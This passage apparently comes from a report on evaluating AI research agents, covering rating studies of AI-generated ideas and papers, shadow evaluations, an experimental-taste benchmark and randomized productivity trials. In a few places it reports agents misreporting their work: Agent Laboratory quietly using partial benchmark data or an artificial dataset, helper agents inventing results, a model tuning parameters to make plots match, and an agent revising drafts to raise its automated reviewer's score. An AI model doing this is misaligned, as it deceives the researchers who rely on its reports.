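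Co-pilot users gave lower ratings than people who had only read a finished paper. Doctoral students who read o1-mini's autonomous papers rated the experiments 3.2 out of 5 and the usefulness of such a tool 4.3. Co-pilot users, answering the same questions about their own papers, gave 2.38 and 3.75. Schmidgall and colleagues attribute this to users' difficulty in getting the agents to do exactly what they had in mind. Readers cannot notice this problem because only the user knows what the paper was supposed to be.

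Readers' ratings of usefulness also had little to do with the quality of the science. Among the autonomous papers, those on whether word order affects how language models answer multiple-choice questions got the highest average ratings for writing and usefulness, but tied for the lowest rating for their experiments. One would expect this if polished output sways readers.

None of these numbers measures practical utility. Raters were told to ask whether the output was useful to build on, and not to compare it with what a human would produce. Without that baseline, the ratings can't show whether the tool helped. o1-mini took about an hour to produce a paper autonomously, at a cost of $7.51, but that hour excludes the time a co-pilot user spends reading and correcting the work at each checkpoint. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that a future study follow researchers over time with and without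 Agent Laboratory.

Reviewers who see only the paper can also miss faults in the work behind it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested Agent Laboratory repeatedly and inspected the code it wrote. In one run, the system used only part of the benchmark data it was supposed to use, and in another it generated an artificial dataset. It didn't disclose this in either paper, so even a careful reviewer could have scored them as honest evaluations.

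### What scientists want from an AI's ideas

Ideas are quicker to rate than papers, so researchers have collected far more ratings of them. For *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024), research group leaders rated roughly 4,400 AI suggestions personalised to them, and gave about a quarter of them a 4 or 5 out of 5 for interest. That may be a good rate for a brainstorming tool, since it takes only minutes to read four suggestions and find one worth considering. But the leaders were no more interested in ideas that combined concepts with high predicted citations than in ideas that combined concepts at random. The ideas that interest experts may be quite different from those likely to be cited.

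Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the largest study of this kind in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine but also in chemistry and social science, to rate hypotheses proposed by LLMs. An LLM first extracted the puzzle, the background and the authors' hypotheses from each preprint. The researchers then gave 26 LLMs only the puzzle and the background, and asked each to propose hypotheses. Each author received five of these hypotheses, chosen to differ from one another, and rated how novel, feasible and likely to be true each was, and how willing they would be to pursue it.

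In all, 6,749 scientists took part. After removing careless responses, Bao and colleagues had 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 of them. Authors are unusually well qualified to judge ideas about their own puzzles, but they are also unusually attached to their own answers, and the results reflect that attachment.

Scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, which they rated as more feasible and more likely to be true, though less novel. The preference remained when Bao and colleagues compared hypotheses that the same scientist had rated equally on all three qualities. It may be partly sensible, since a laboratory already has the equipment and skills to pursue ideas close to its previous work. But it means that a high rating partly measures familiarity. An agent tuned to earn high ratings could end up telling scientists what they already think, which would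 be least helpful to a cross-domain expert looking for another field's approach.

The scientists also preferred safe ideas to surprising ones. An extra point for an idea's probability of being true raised their willingness by 0.31, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty.

More senior scientists were less willing to pursue the AI's hypotheses, even though they rated them no lower for novelty, feasibility or probability. The difference in willingness between the least and most cited scientists was 0.16, about the same as the effect of a half-point difference in the probability rating. We can't tell from the ratings whether junior researchers were more open-minded or senior ones had learned caution from past projects.

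Ratings also don't cover ideas that agents fail to propose. Bao and colleagues looked for such omissions by counting null hypotheses, which predict that an effect is absent, for example that a drug makes no difference to survival. Human authors proposed a null in only 0.8 percent of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6 percent of the cases where the authors had proposed a null, no model did. Even when given more of the paper or allowed to search the web, the models still proposed nulls less often than the human authors.

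A good null hypothesis can keep a laboratory from pursuing a hopeless line of work, which is one of the main benefits supporters hope agents will bring. But the gap may matter less than it seems, because a fair test of whether a drug works can also show that it doesn't. The comparison was also uneven, since the authors had preliminary results and laboratory experience that the models lacked. Still, a student who relies on an agent for hypotheses should probably ask it for reasons to expect no effect.

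A more basic limit of the study as evidence about co-pilots is that the models proposed ideas once, without discussion. A scientist who argues with an agent for an afternoon may end up with a better idea than any of the five. The scientists also knew that an AI had written the ideas, so Bao and colleagues cannot separate their opinion of an idea from their opinion of its source. The scientists could also say they were "willing to pursue" an idea without committing to any work on it.

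### Automated judges

Because experts' time is expensive, developers often have another LLM do the rating. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same instructions and scales as the scientists. The correlation between a model's ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35, so a model's ratings accounted for at most about 12 percent of the variation in the scientists'. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the models rated almost everything in the upper middle of the scale. Telling the models to use extreme scores made little difference.

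Two of the models also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the human authors' own. One gave the AI hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67 out of 9 and the human ones 4.36. The scientists did not rate their own hypotheses, so there are no expert ratings to compare with this result. But it should worry anyone who uses one LLM to show that another is creative.

The weak correlation is partly due to disagreement among experts. Bao and colleagues found that independent reviewers of 26,731 conference submissions agreed on which of two papers was better only 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the researchers asked LLM judges to choose directly between two hypotheses, the judges matched the scientist's preference 53 to 61 percent of the time, although rewording the question could change their answers.

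Training can improve an automated judge. Bao and colleagues trained a small open model on the scientists' ratings, and in biology its choice of the more novel hypothesis then matched a scientist's 69 percent of the time. Such a judge could help sort a long list of suggestions. But it has learned what scientists like, including their preference for familiar ideas, and would need further training as their tastes changed.

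Agent Laboratory shows that automated reviewers can rate whole papers much higher than humans do. Schmidgall and colleagues used an automated reviewer that had earlier been 65 percent accurate at predicting which of 500 conference papers from 2022 were accepted, compared with 66 percent for humans. It gave the papers that Agent Laboratory wrote autonomously an average of 6.1 out of 10, above the average for an accepted NeurIPS paper, while human reviewers gave them 3.8.

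The reason may be that Agent Laboratory scores its own drafts with the same kind of reviewer and keeps revising them to raise the score. A high final score therefore partly measures how well the agent has adapted to the reviewer, and a judge that works well on papers by people may fail on papers by agents. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also cites evidence that LLM reviewers give too much weight to technical validity and less weight than experts do to novelty.

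### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

Experts who see only a proposal have to rate the idea without seeing how it works in practice. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a Stanford team had specialists in natural language processing, the field that builds language software, rate proposals by other specialists and by an AI agent. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel, but nobody had yet tried the ideas.

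Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had people carry out some of the same proposals. Each participant chose topics they knew and was then randomly assigned an idea from either a human or the AI. They had up to three months to write the code, run the experiments and produce a four-page paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. 43 experienced researchers completed 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas, spending an average of 103 hours each. 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas had come from, wrote 181 reviews of the results.

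| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures as proposals. After people carried out the ideas, the AI ideas' scores fell by one to two points, while the human ideas' scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness barely changed. The AI's ideas then scored lower than the human ones on every measure.

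That final reversal could be chance, because 43 projects are too few to establish which group was better in the end. (The difference is significant on most measures if each review counts as separate evidence, but reviews of the same project are not independent.) The firmer result is that the scores of the AI's ideas fell significantly further. Only some reviewers of the finished projects had also reviewed the proposals, but this was true for both groups of ideas, so harsher reviewers would not explain why one group's scores fell more.

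The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. When reading a proposal, reviewers often assumed the method would work. One wrote that a paper's value was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". When reviewers could see results, they noticed that a method barely beat a simple alternative, needed too much computing, or lacked a comparison with earlier work.

Some AI proposals also called for more work than anyone could do in the time available. One included recruiting native speakers of several languages to judge a model's answers, and a reviewer was excited about that part. The person who carried out the project used an LLM judge instead, which a later reviewer counted as a weakness. Planned human evaluations were dropped in this way for six AI ideas and no human ones. But the gap remained when Si and colleagues excluded those six, so unrealistic plans explain only a small part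 of it.

Scores for proposals correlated weakly with scores for results in most cases. The AI ideas that reviewers had found most exciting as proposals tended to be rated less exciting after they were carried out. A student who picked the most exciting proposal from an AI's list could have spent 100 hours on it before learning that it was less exciting than it had seemed.

Si and colleagues tested ideas from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and all the ideas were about new ways to prompt language models. Later models may propose better ones, and the gap may be different in fields where experiments take longer. The participants also had to keep to the proposed method, whereas a scientist working with a co-pilot could change the idea halfway through or drop it after a week of poor results, and might lose much less than 100 hours. In that sense, the study supports using agents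 for quick first tests, since a short trial is more useful than another round of ratings if an idea's promise is so hard to judge on paper.

### What satisfaction scores are good for

Satisfaction surveys remain common because they are easy to run. *AgentPanel* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an online forum where hundreds of AI agents discuss research questions that people post. Twenty participants submitted their own questions, came back later to read the replies, and filled in a questionnaire. They rated the forum's usefulness at 6.05 out of 7, and no item averaged below 5.5. Sixty-five percent preferred the forum to their usual LLM tools for finding a broader range of research directions.

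The participants made that comparison from memory rather than by taking the same question to both, and they rated the ideas before anyone had tested them. The survey is good evidence that these 20 people enjoyed seeing several points of view, but very weak evidence that their research improved.

Even so, developers can learn from the less flattering answers. Only 45 percent of AgentPanel's users thought its suggestions were more feasible than those from their usual tools, so people who were happy with the forum still distinguished breadth from practicality. Agent Laboratory's users asked for better ways to inspect intermediate results, and developers can learn more from that request than from an average usefulness rating of 3.5.

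Expert ratings can also rule out some uses of an agent. When human reviewers give an agent's papers 3.8 out of 10, a laboratory has good reason not to submit such papers unchanged. A high rating is harder to interpret, and it deserves more weight if the rater knew what the agent was supposed to do, could see the code and data, and had seen the results. Si and colleagues' reviewers had the code and the results, so their scores are the most informative of those described here. But they compared the AI's ideas with other people's ideas, and finding out whether an agent helps students requires comparing students who have one with students who don't.

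## How agents do when experts test them on their own

Scientists who plan to work with a co-pilot need to know what it gets wrong on its own, because they will have to do those parts themselves. Ratings of finished papers give some idea, but most reviewers spend only a few hours on a question they have never worked on. In 2026, several groups ran more demanding tests, in which either people who knew the problem well or a computer graded the results. The results seem to contradict each other. In August, the scientists who had posed two research questions clearly rejected the agents' answers. In October, a model chose experiments more efficiently than the best of a group of recruited experts.

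### Two questions with no answer online

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced shadow evaluations, in which an agent is given the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors review its answer as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot find the paper's results online, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same question.

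Kirgis and colleagues wanted an alternative to blind peer review, which some developers have used to show what their autonomous systems can do. Sakana AI, for example, submitted three papers by a later version of The AI Scientist to a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But peer review decisions are partly random. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Agents also write papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes.

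The two test questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was whether researchers can break a language model's personality down into separate traits, then measure and adjust them by changing the model's internal weights. The second was how to build an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, that goes off only when new data differ from the old in a way that makes the predictions worse.

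Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional credits for graphics processors (GPUs), its own computer and full web access. It could start helper agents and send its drafts to several AI reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues stepped in three times: to patch a bug in the software running the agents, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable rewrite. They gave no advice specific to either question.

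| Authors' rating | Personality traits | TabPFN alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "Reject" | 1, "Strong Reject" |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, objected most to its reasoning. The agent had tried a few warning signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, called its experiments "bizarre" and its writing so hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done.

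### Good engineering and poor judgement

The agents did all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed rented GPUs that kept crashing, and wrote code that reproduced every result. This surprised the study's collaborators. Of the eleven who answered a question about it beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' literature reviews also impressed the reviewers, who thought the agents' starting hypotheses resembled their own early approaches.

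Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case before the final draft. Schwartz had a worse experience with an older model, which adjusted parameters to make plots match.

Kirgis and colleagues then read the agents' logs to find out why competent work produced weak papers, and describe five recurring failures.

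The agents' most basic problem was misjudging how much evidence a publishable conclusion needs. They tested promising ideas on small datasets, mostly artificial or hand-picked, and dropped the ideas when the tests failed, even though a test that is too small can miss a real effect, just as one with a bug can. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours.

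The agents also responded unimaginatively to criticism from their own AI reviewer, adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers raised later. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents failed to set priorities, since the fatal objections were listed with many minor ones and the agents gave them all similar weight.

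Neither agent ever abandoned its approach and started again, although each could have handed the question to a helper agent that had not seen the failed attempts. The study's design may have contributed to this, because the agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had nothing worth publishing.

The two agents also used their time and money poorly. Both spent less than half of their model credits, and one announced seven hours before the deadline that it was finished, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents' estimates of how long work takes come from text about people, who cannot revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

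Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. One agent never used its paid credit for the best AI reviewer available to it.

To find out whether the model or its software was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, running in OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex. This agent did find a real dataset, but its experiments were again too small, and it contributed nothing new. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost 100 hours unused.

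Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. It covers only two papers, both in machine learning. The reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they had already answered the same question themselves, so they may have preferred their own approach. They are also co-authors of the study, and some of its core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. Such bias might lower a score from 3 to 2, but it can't explain the excess pages or the unspent money, and six failed signals plainly do not rule out a seventh.

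A supervisor could have corrected most of these failures in a sentence, such as "use real data" or "you have four days left, so go back to your second idea". A student could have kept track of the time and page count. But recognising which of twenty objections is fatal to a paper takes experience that junior researchers are still acquiring. A cross-domain expert would probably distrust a sweeping conclusion from a few failed tests, but might not know which datasets researchers in the other field regard as toys. Kirgis and colleagues did not test how much a few such corrections would have improved the papers.

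### Office work at Epoch AI

Opus 4.8 is no longer Anthropic's best model, so newer models might not have some of these weaknesses. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested newer models on the work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. Like the shadow evaluations, the test compares a model's work with what an expert would accept. Graders marked this work by hand, using the standards they apply to human colleagues.

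In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks. These ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The models had to gather the context themselves and use the same kinds of tools as Epoch's staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. In November, Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. None of the six models in the November results met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

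On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. These faults closely resemble those in the shadow evaluations, so they have persisted beyond at least one generation of models. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let an agent decide when its draft is finished.

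Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, but they were 17 points apart when tested on Epoch's own work. A laboratory choosing between two agents would learn more by trying both on a few of its own tasks than by comparing their benchmark scores.

A score of 82 percent doesn't mean that the agent saves 82 percent of the work, because some errors take longer to fix than others. An editor can fix badly labelled charts in a draft article in ten minutes, but if the draft misses the main finding, someone has to go back to the data, and they will do so only if they suspect that something is missing.

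### Better than experts at choosing experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested a narrower skill they call experimental taste, which is how well someone chooses experiments and learns from the results when the problem is fixed. They wrote eight new tasks in AI research, such as choosing the text to train a language model on.

The model described each experiment only in words, and a separate coding agent wrote the code, ran it and sent back a report with a score. Every attempt used the same coding agent so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, many from leading companies and universities. The experts worked through the same coding agent but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became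 the baseline.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed to reach a score ÷ GPU hours the model needed to reach the same score

The multiplier is the expert's time divided by the model's, so if the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, it is 2. A model and an expert rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each took to reach the lower of the two final scores. They then average over attempts and tasks.

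Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so on a typical task it would have matched 40 hours of an expert's experiments in about 17 hours. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied enormously between tasks. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary.

The experts were still better at telling real improvements from luck. Two training runs of the same design can give slightly different scores, so the strongest experts measured that variation in their first experiment and later ignored any smaller improvement. Fable 5.1, one of the better models, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. Without that check, a student who sees a score go up could wrongly assume that the last change caused it.

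Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for inventions, meaning submissions with a component that does not exist in the literature. They found none in the models' 540 submissions or in the experts' submissions. About 72 percent of the experts' submissions combined known methods, 20 percent tuned a standard one, and 8 percent changed part of one. The eight tasks evidently do not require invention, so the result is not evidence that people would have invented something where the models did not.

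In one variation, Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, spend more time thinking while its experiments ran. It then often wrote down a numerical prediction for each result and the conditions under which it would stop the experiment early. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, although the confidence interval includes no improvement. A scientist could ask any agent to write down such predictions and stopping conditions. The predictions also help the person supervising see when a result differs from what the agent predicted.

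### Why the same model passes one test and fails another

The results differ mainly because the tasks differ, not because TasteVal tested newer models. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Opus 4.8, the model that wrote the two rejected papers. Its multiplier was 0.84, with a confidence interval from 0.45 to 1.78, which puts it roughly level with the best expert on each task. It did about as well when it wrote the code itself.

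TasteVal's tasks are verifiable. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problem, supplied the data and gave the model a reliable score within minutes of each experiment. A model that had a bad idea got a low score and could try something else. The shadow evaluations used open-ended tasks, in which the agent had to choose its own data and decide what evidence would settle the question. It received plenty of feedback, but as written criticism that it had to weigh. Four of the five failures that Kirgis and colleagues describe concern decisions that a score would have made easier or unnecessary, while the fifth, forgetting instructions, has little to do with scoring.

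Jaffe and Sherburn altered four tasks so that the model knew a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and had no official data to practise on. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be chance, since there were only four tasks, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts could see their scores. Still, almost everything else stayed the same, so this is the most direct evidence that a clear score accounts for much of the models' success. Even these versions were easier than a real project, because someone else had chosen the problem.

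Choosing the problem is a separate skill. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. On 92 pairs about which the researchers were confident, Fable 5 agreed with them 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and another researcher would agree an estimated 77 percent of the time.

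Jaffe and Sherburn object that TASTE measures agreement with experts' preferences, whereas TasteVal measures what happened when someone ran the experiment. This is a serious objection because, in the study by Si and colleagues, reviewers' enthusiasm for a proposal poorly predicted how the finished project turned out. A model that disagrees with the experts may sometimes be right, but nobody has shown that it is. A student who asks a model which of two projects to spend a year on is therefore getting advice that falls well short of a second expert opinion.

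The two main results are compatible because Opus 4.8 could search well for a better answer when someone had defined "better", but did badly when it had to work out the definition. The scientist's job is therefore to turn as much of the project as possible into something with a trustworthy score. The ecologist with thousands of hours of bird recordings could label a few hundred clips from sites that the agent never sees, and let the agent try any method of identifying the birds in them. This takes knowledge of birds but hardly any knowledge of machine learning. The ecologist would still have to judge whether the resulting counts answer the ecological question.

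### When a computer can check every step

Mathematics shows how far AI can get when its work can be checked completely. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reported that Alpöge found the proof with Claude. It ran to 17 million lines in the formal language Lean, too long for anyone to referee by reading. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported computer checks that confirmed the result and also a shorter version of 76,000 lines.

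The rejected TabPFN paper failed because its agent concluded from a few unsuccessful attempts that something was impossible. Lean's proof checker would have rejected that step. An AI writing proofs in Lean can make any number of bad guesses along the way because the checker keeps them out of the finished proof, whereas a bad guess in an ordinary paper can remain until someone notices it.

The proof, however, was a collaboration between a person and an AI. In an account by Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The question was also extremely well defined. Mathematicians had long agreed on what it meant and that it mattered, and a person only has to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the same conjecture. Africa and his colleagues had no such agreement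 about which personality traits were worth measuring, and no program could have detected that the agent had picked the wrong ones.

Most research falls between these cases, and a single project usually contains both kinds of task. For example, researchers can verify a circuit simulation but not a judgment about which circuit would be useful. A mechanical check can make up for much of the experience a junior researcher lacks, but only on the parts of the project it covers.

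### What OpenAI counts as a research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, announced that the company had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI uses the term for a system that completes clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. A person directs the system, so it is a co-pilot. The definition is narrower than the name suggests, because a human intern is often given a vague question and learns to make it precise.

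OpenAI based the announcement on its own measurements and gave no pass mark for the system. Its most relevant evidence comes from records of how its researchers used coding agents between January and July. Another AI agent classified each task as a success or a failure, and OpenAI counted only the tasks whose outcome it could establish. Success rates generally rose for both easier and harder tasks. Leaving out the uncertain cases is reasonable, but it probably removes many open-ended tasks, the kind on which agents did worst in the other tests.

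More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI also says that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so the multi-day tasks in its definition presumably need even more. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

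AI agents seem to have been most helpful with engineering, as in the shadow evaluations. OpenAI's staff report that the agents are very good at fixing problems with the company's internal research systems. Several teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. A new researcher can now get this help at any hour, though they may meet fewer of the colleagues who used to provide it.

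OpenAI's own research staff made the interventions, and they work with these systems every day and can recognize a failing experiment. A success rate that depends on their interventions measures the agent and the researcher together. A first-year student who gave the same agent the same task could miss when it needed correcting and get a much worse result.

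## Controlled experiments with people who use AI

Four experiments from 2025 and 2026 randomized either which participants could use AI or which tasks they could use it on. This provides a baseline, which OpenAI's success rates lack. Participants attempted basic laboratory work, fixed software they knew well, learned a new programming tool, or looked for mistakes in a finished paper. None of the experiments followed junior researchers through a whole project with an agent, but a planned trial with junior economists may partly fill this gap.

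### Novices at the laboratory bench

In the largest experiment, run in the summer of 2025, 153 people spent eight weeks attempting five tasks that required basic laboratory skills (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). About four in five were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the leading LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet, but the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of.

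The researchers wanted to know whether LLMs make it easier for untrained people to acquire skills that could be misused, so they gave participants as little help as possible. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and could not ask other people for advice. Everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs before being randomly assigned to a group. The staff who scored the results did not know which group had produced them.

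The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with LLMs did (5.2 percent), as did five people without them (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with LLMs cutting a novice's chance of finishing to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

The interval is so wide because very few participants finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without LLMs and 40 percent with them. They calculate that, at the actual rates, a true doubling of the odds would have been statistically significant only about 36 percent of the time, so the lack of a significant difference does not show whether LLMs made a difference.

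Partial progress is more informative. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model, they estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability, depending on the task, that LLMs helped people get further. In the core task with the highest success rate, 69 percent of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, and the LLM group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.059).

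After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled the tasks. They estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, and a very large one is unlikely.

Partial progress may be more useful to a student than it was to these participants, because a student in an ordinary laboratory can ask a postdoc about the last step. But the student would also have received a written protocol and a demonstration on the first day, which would have removed some of the early obstacles that the LLMs seemed to help with. The trial could therefore understate or overstate what a supervised student would gain from an LLM.

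Hong and colleagues suggest that novices gained little partly because they could not recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. On one task that depended on exact specifications, the models often supplied incorrect ones. LLM users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right materials. In the one task with enough successes to analyse, heavy LLM users did no better than light users.

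Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. This makes sense for manual skills, which are easier to show than to describe. The models were chatbots from mid-2025, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Newer models would presumably give fewer wrong specifications, but it is less obvious that they would improve anyone's manual technique.

### Feeling faster and being slower

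The second experiment tested people with much more experience. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI made the programmers slower.

The programmers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, which took about two hours on average. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, using the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Because every programmer worked both with and without AI, differences in skill between people could not explain the result.

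The measure was the percentage change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The programmers reported how long they worked on each task, including any fixes a reviewer later requested. Because these projects have strict standards, the trial comes close to measuring how long it takes to produce a correct result. Becker and colleagues also adjusted for how long the programmers had expected each task to take.

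| | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Forecast by the programmers beforehand | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Estimate by the programmers afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2 to 39 percent, so the true effect could be close to zero. But the 20 percent time saving that the programmers believed they had made is far outside that range.

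The participants' forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the hours the tasks actually took, so they had a reasonable sense of which tasks would take longer. But they misjudged how the AI affected them, both before and after using it in their own work.

Becker and colleagues are not certain why, but their screen recordings give some clues. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for replies and reading them. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may well have made the time seem shorter. The programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code.

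The programmers wrote 47 percent more lines of code per hour of expected task time when they could use AI. A study that measured productivity by lines of code would have found a large gain, and a laboratory that counts pages or figures could get a similar result.

These programmers are like the specialist in the cost model, for whom the agent's speed and the extra checking roughly cancelled out, and very unlike a junior researcher. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew better, and Becker and colleagues note that their results are consistent with large time savings for people working in unfamiliar code. Cross-domain experts would benefit from that, although the trial did not include any. The programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is the finding most likely to apply to students. If people with five years' experience of a project can't tell whether AI is saving them time, a student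 has little chance of knowing, especially one who has never done the task without it.

People don't always overestimate how much AI helps them. In the laboratory trial, people with LLMs rated the models' help lower in week eight than in week two, while people without LLMs became more convinced that they were missing out. This may be because people can easily tell when a laboratory task has failed, whereas programmers who work slowly still end up with working code and may not notice the lost time.

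### Nobody wants to be in the control group

The tools in METR's first trial are now well out of date, and its attempt to repeat the experiment had problems. METR (2026) began the second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new ones took an estimated 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

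Both intervals include zero effect, but METR is more concerned that the estimates probably miss the cases in which AI helps most. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier.

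A made-up example shows how much the choice of tasks can affect the result. A programmer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours without it and two hours with it. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 64 percent. If the programmer leaves the two long tasks out, the experiment will show no saving.

It has also become harder to measure how long tasks take, because some programmers started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much. It is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, tasks that the researchers set, and assigning AI by person instead of by task.

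A laboratory that tests an agent on its own students will probably meet the same resistance. Students may be more willing to give up AI for an afternoon than for a semester, but they can't do much research in an afternoon.

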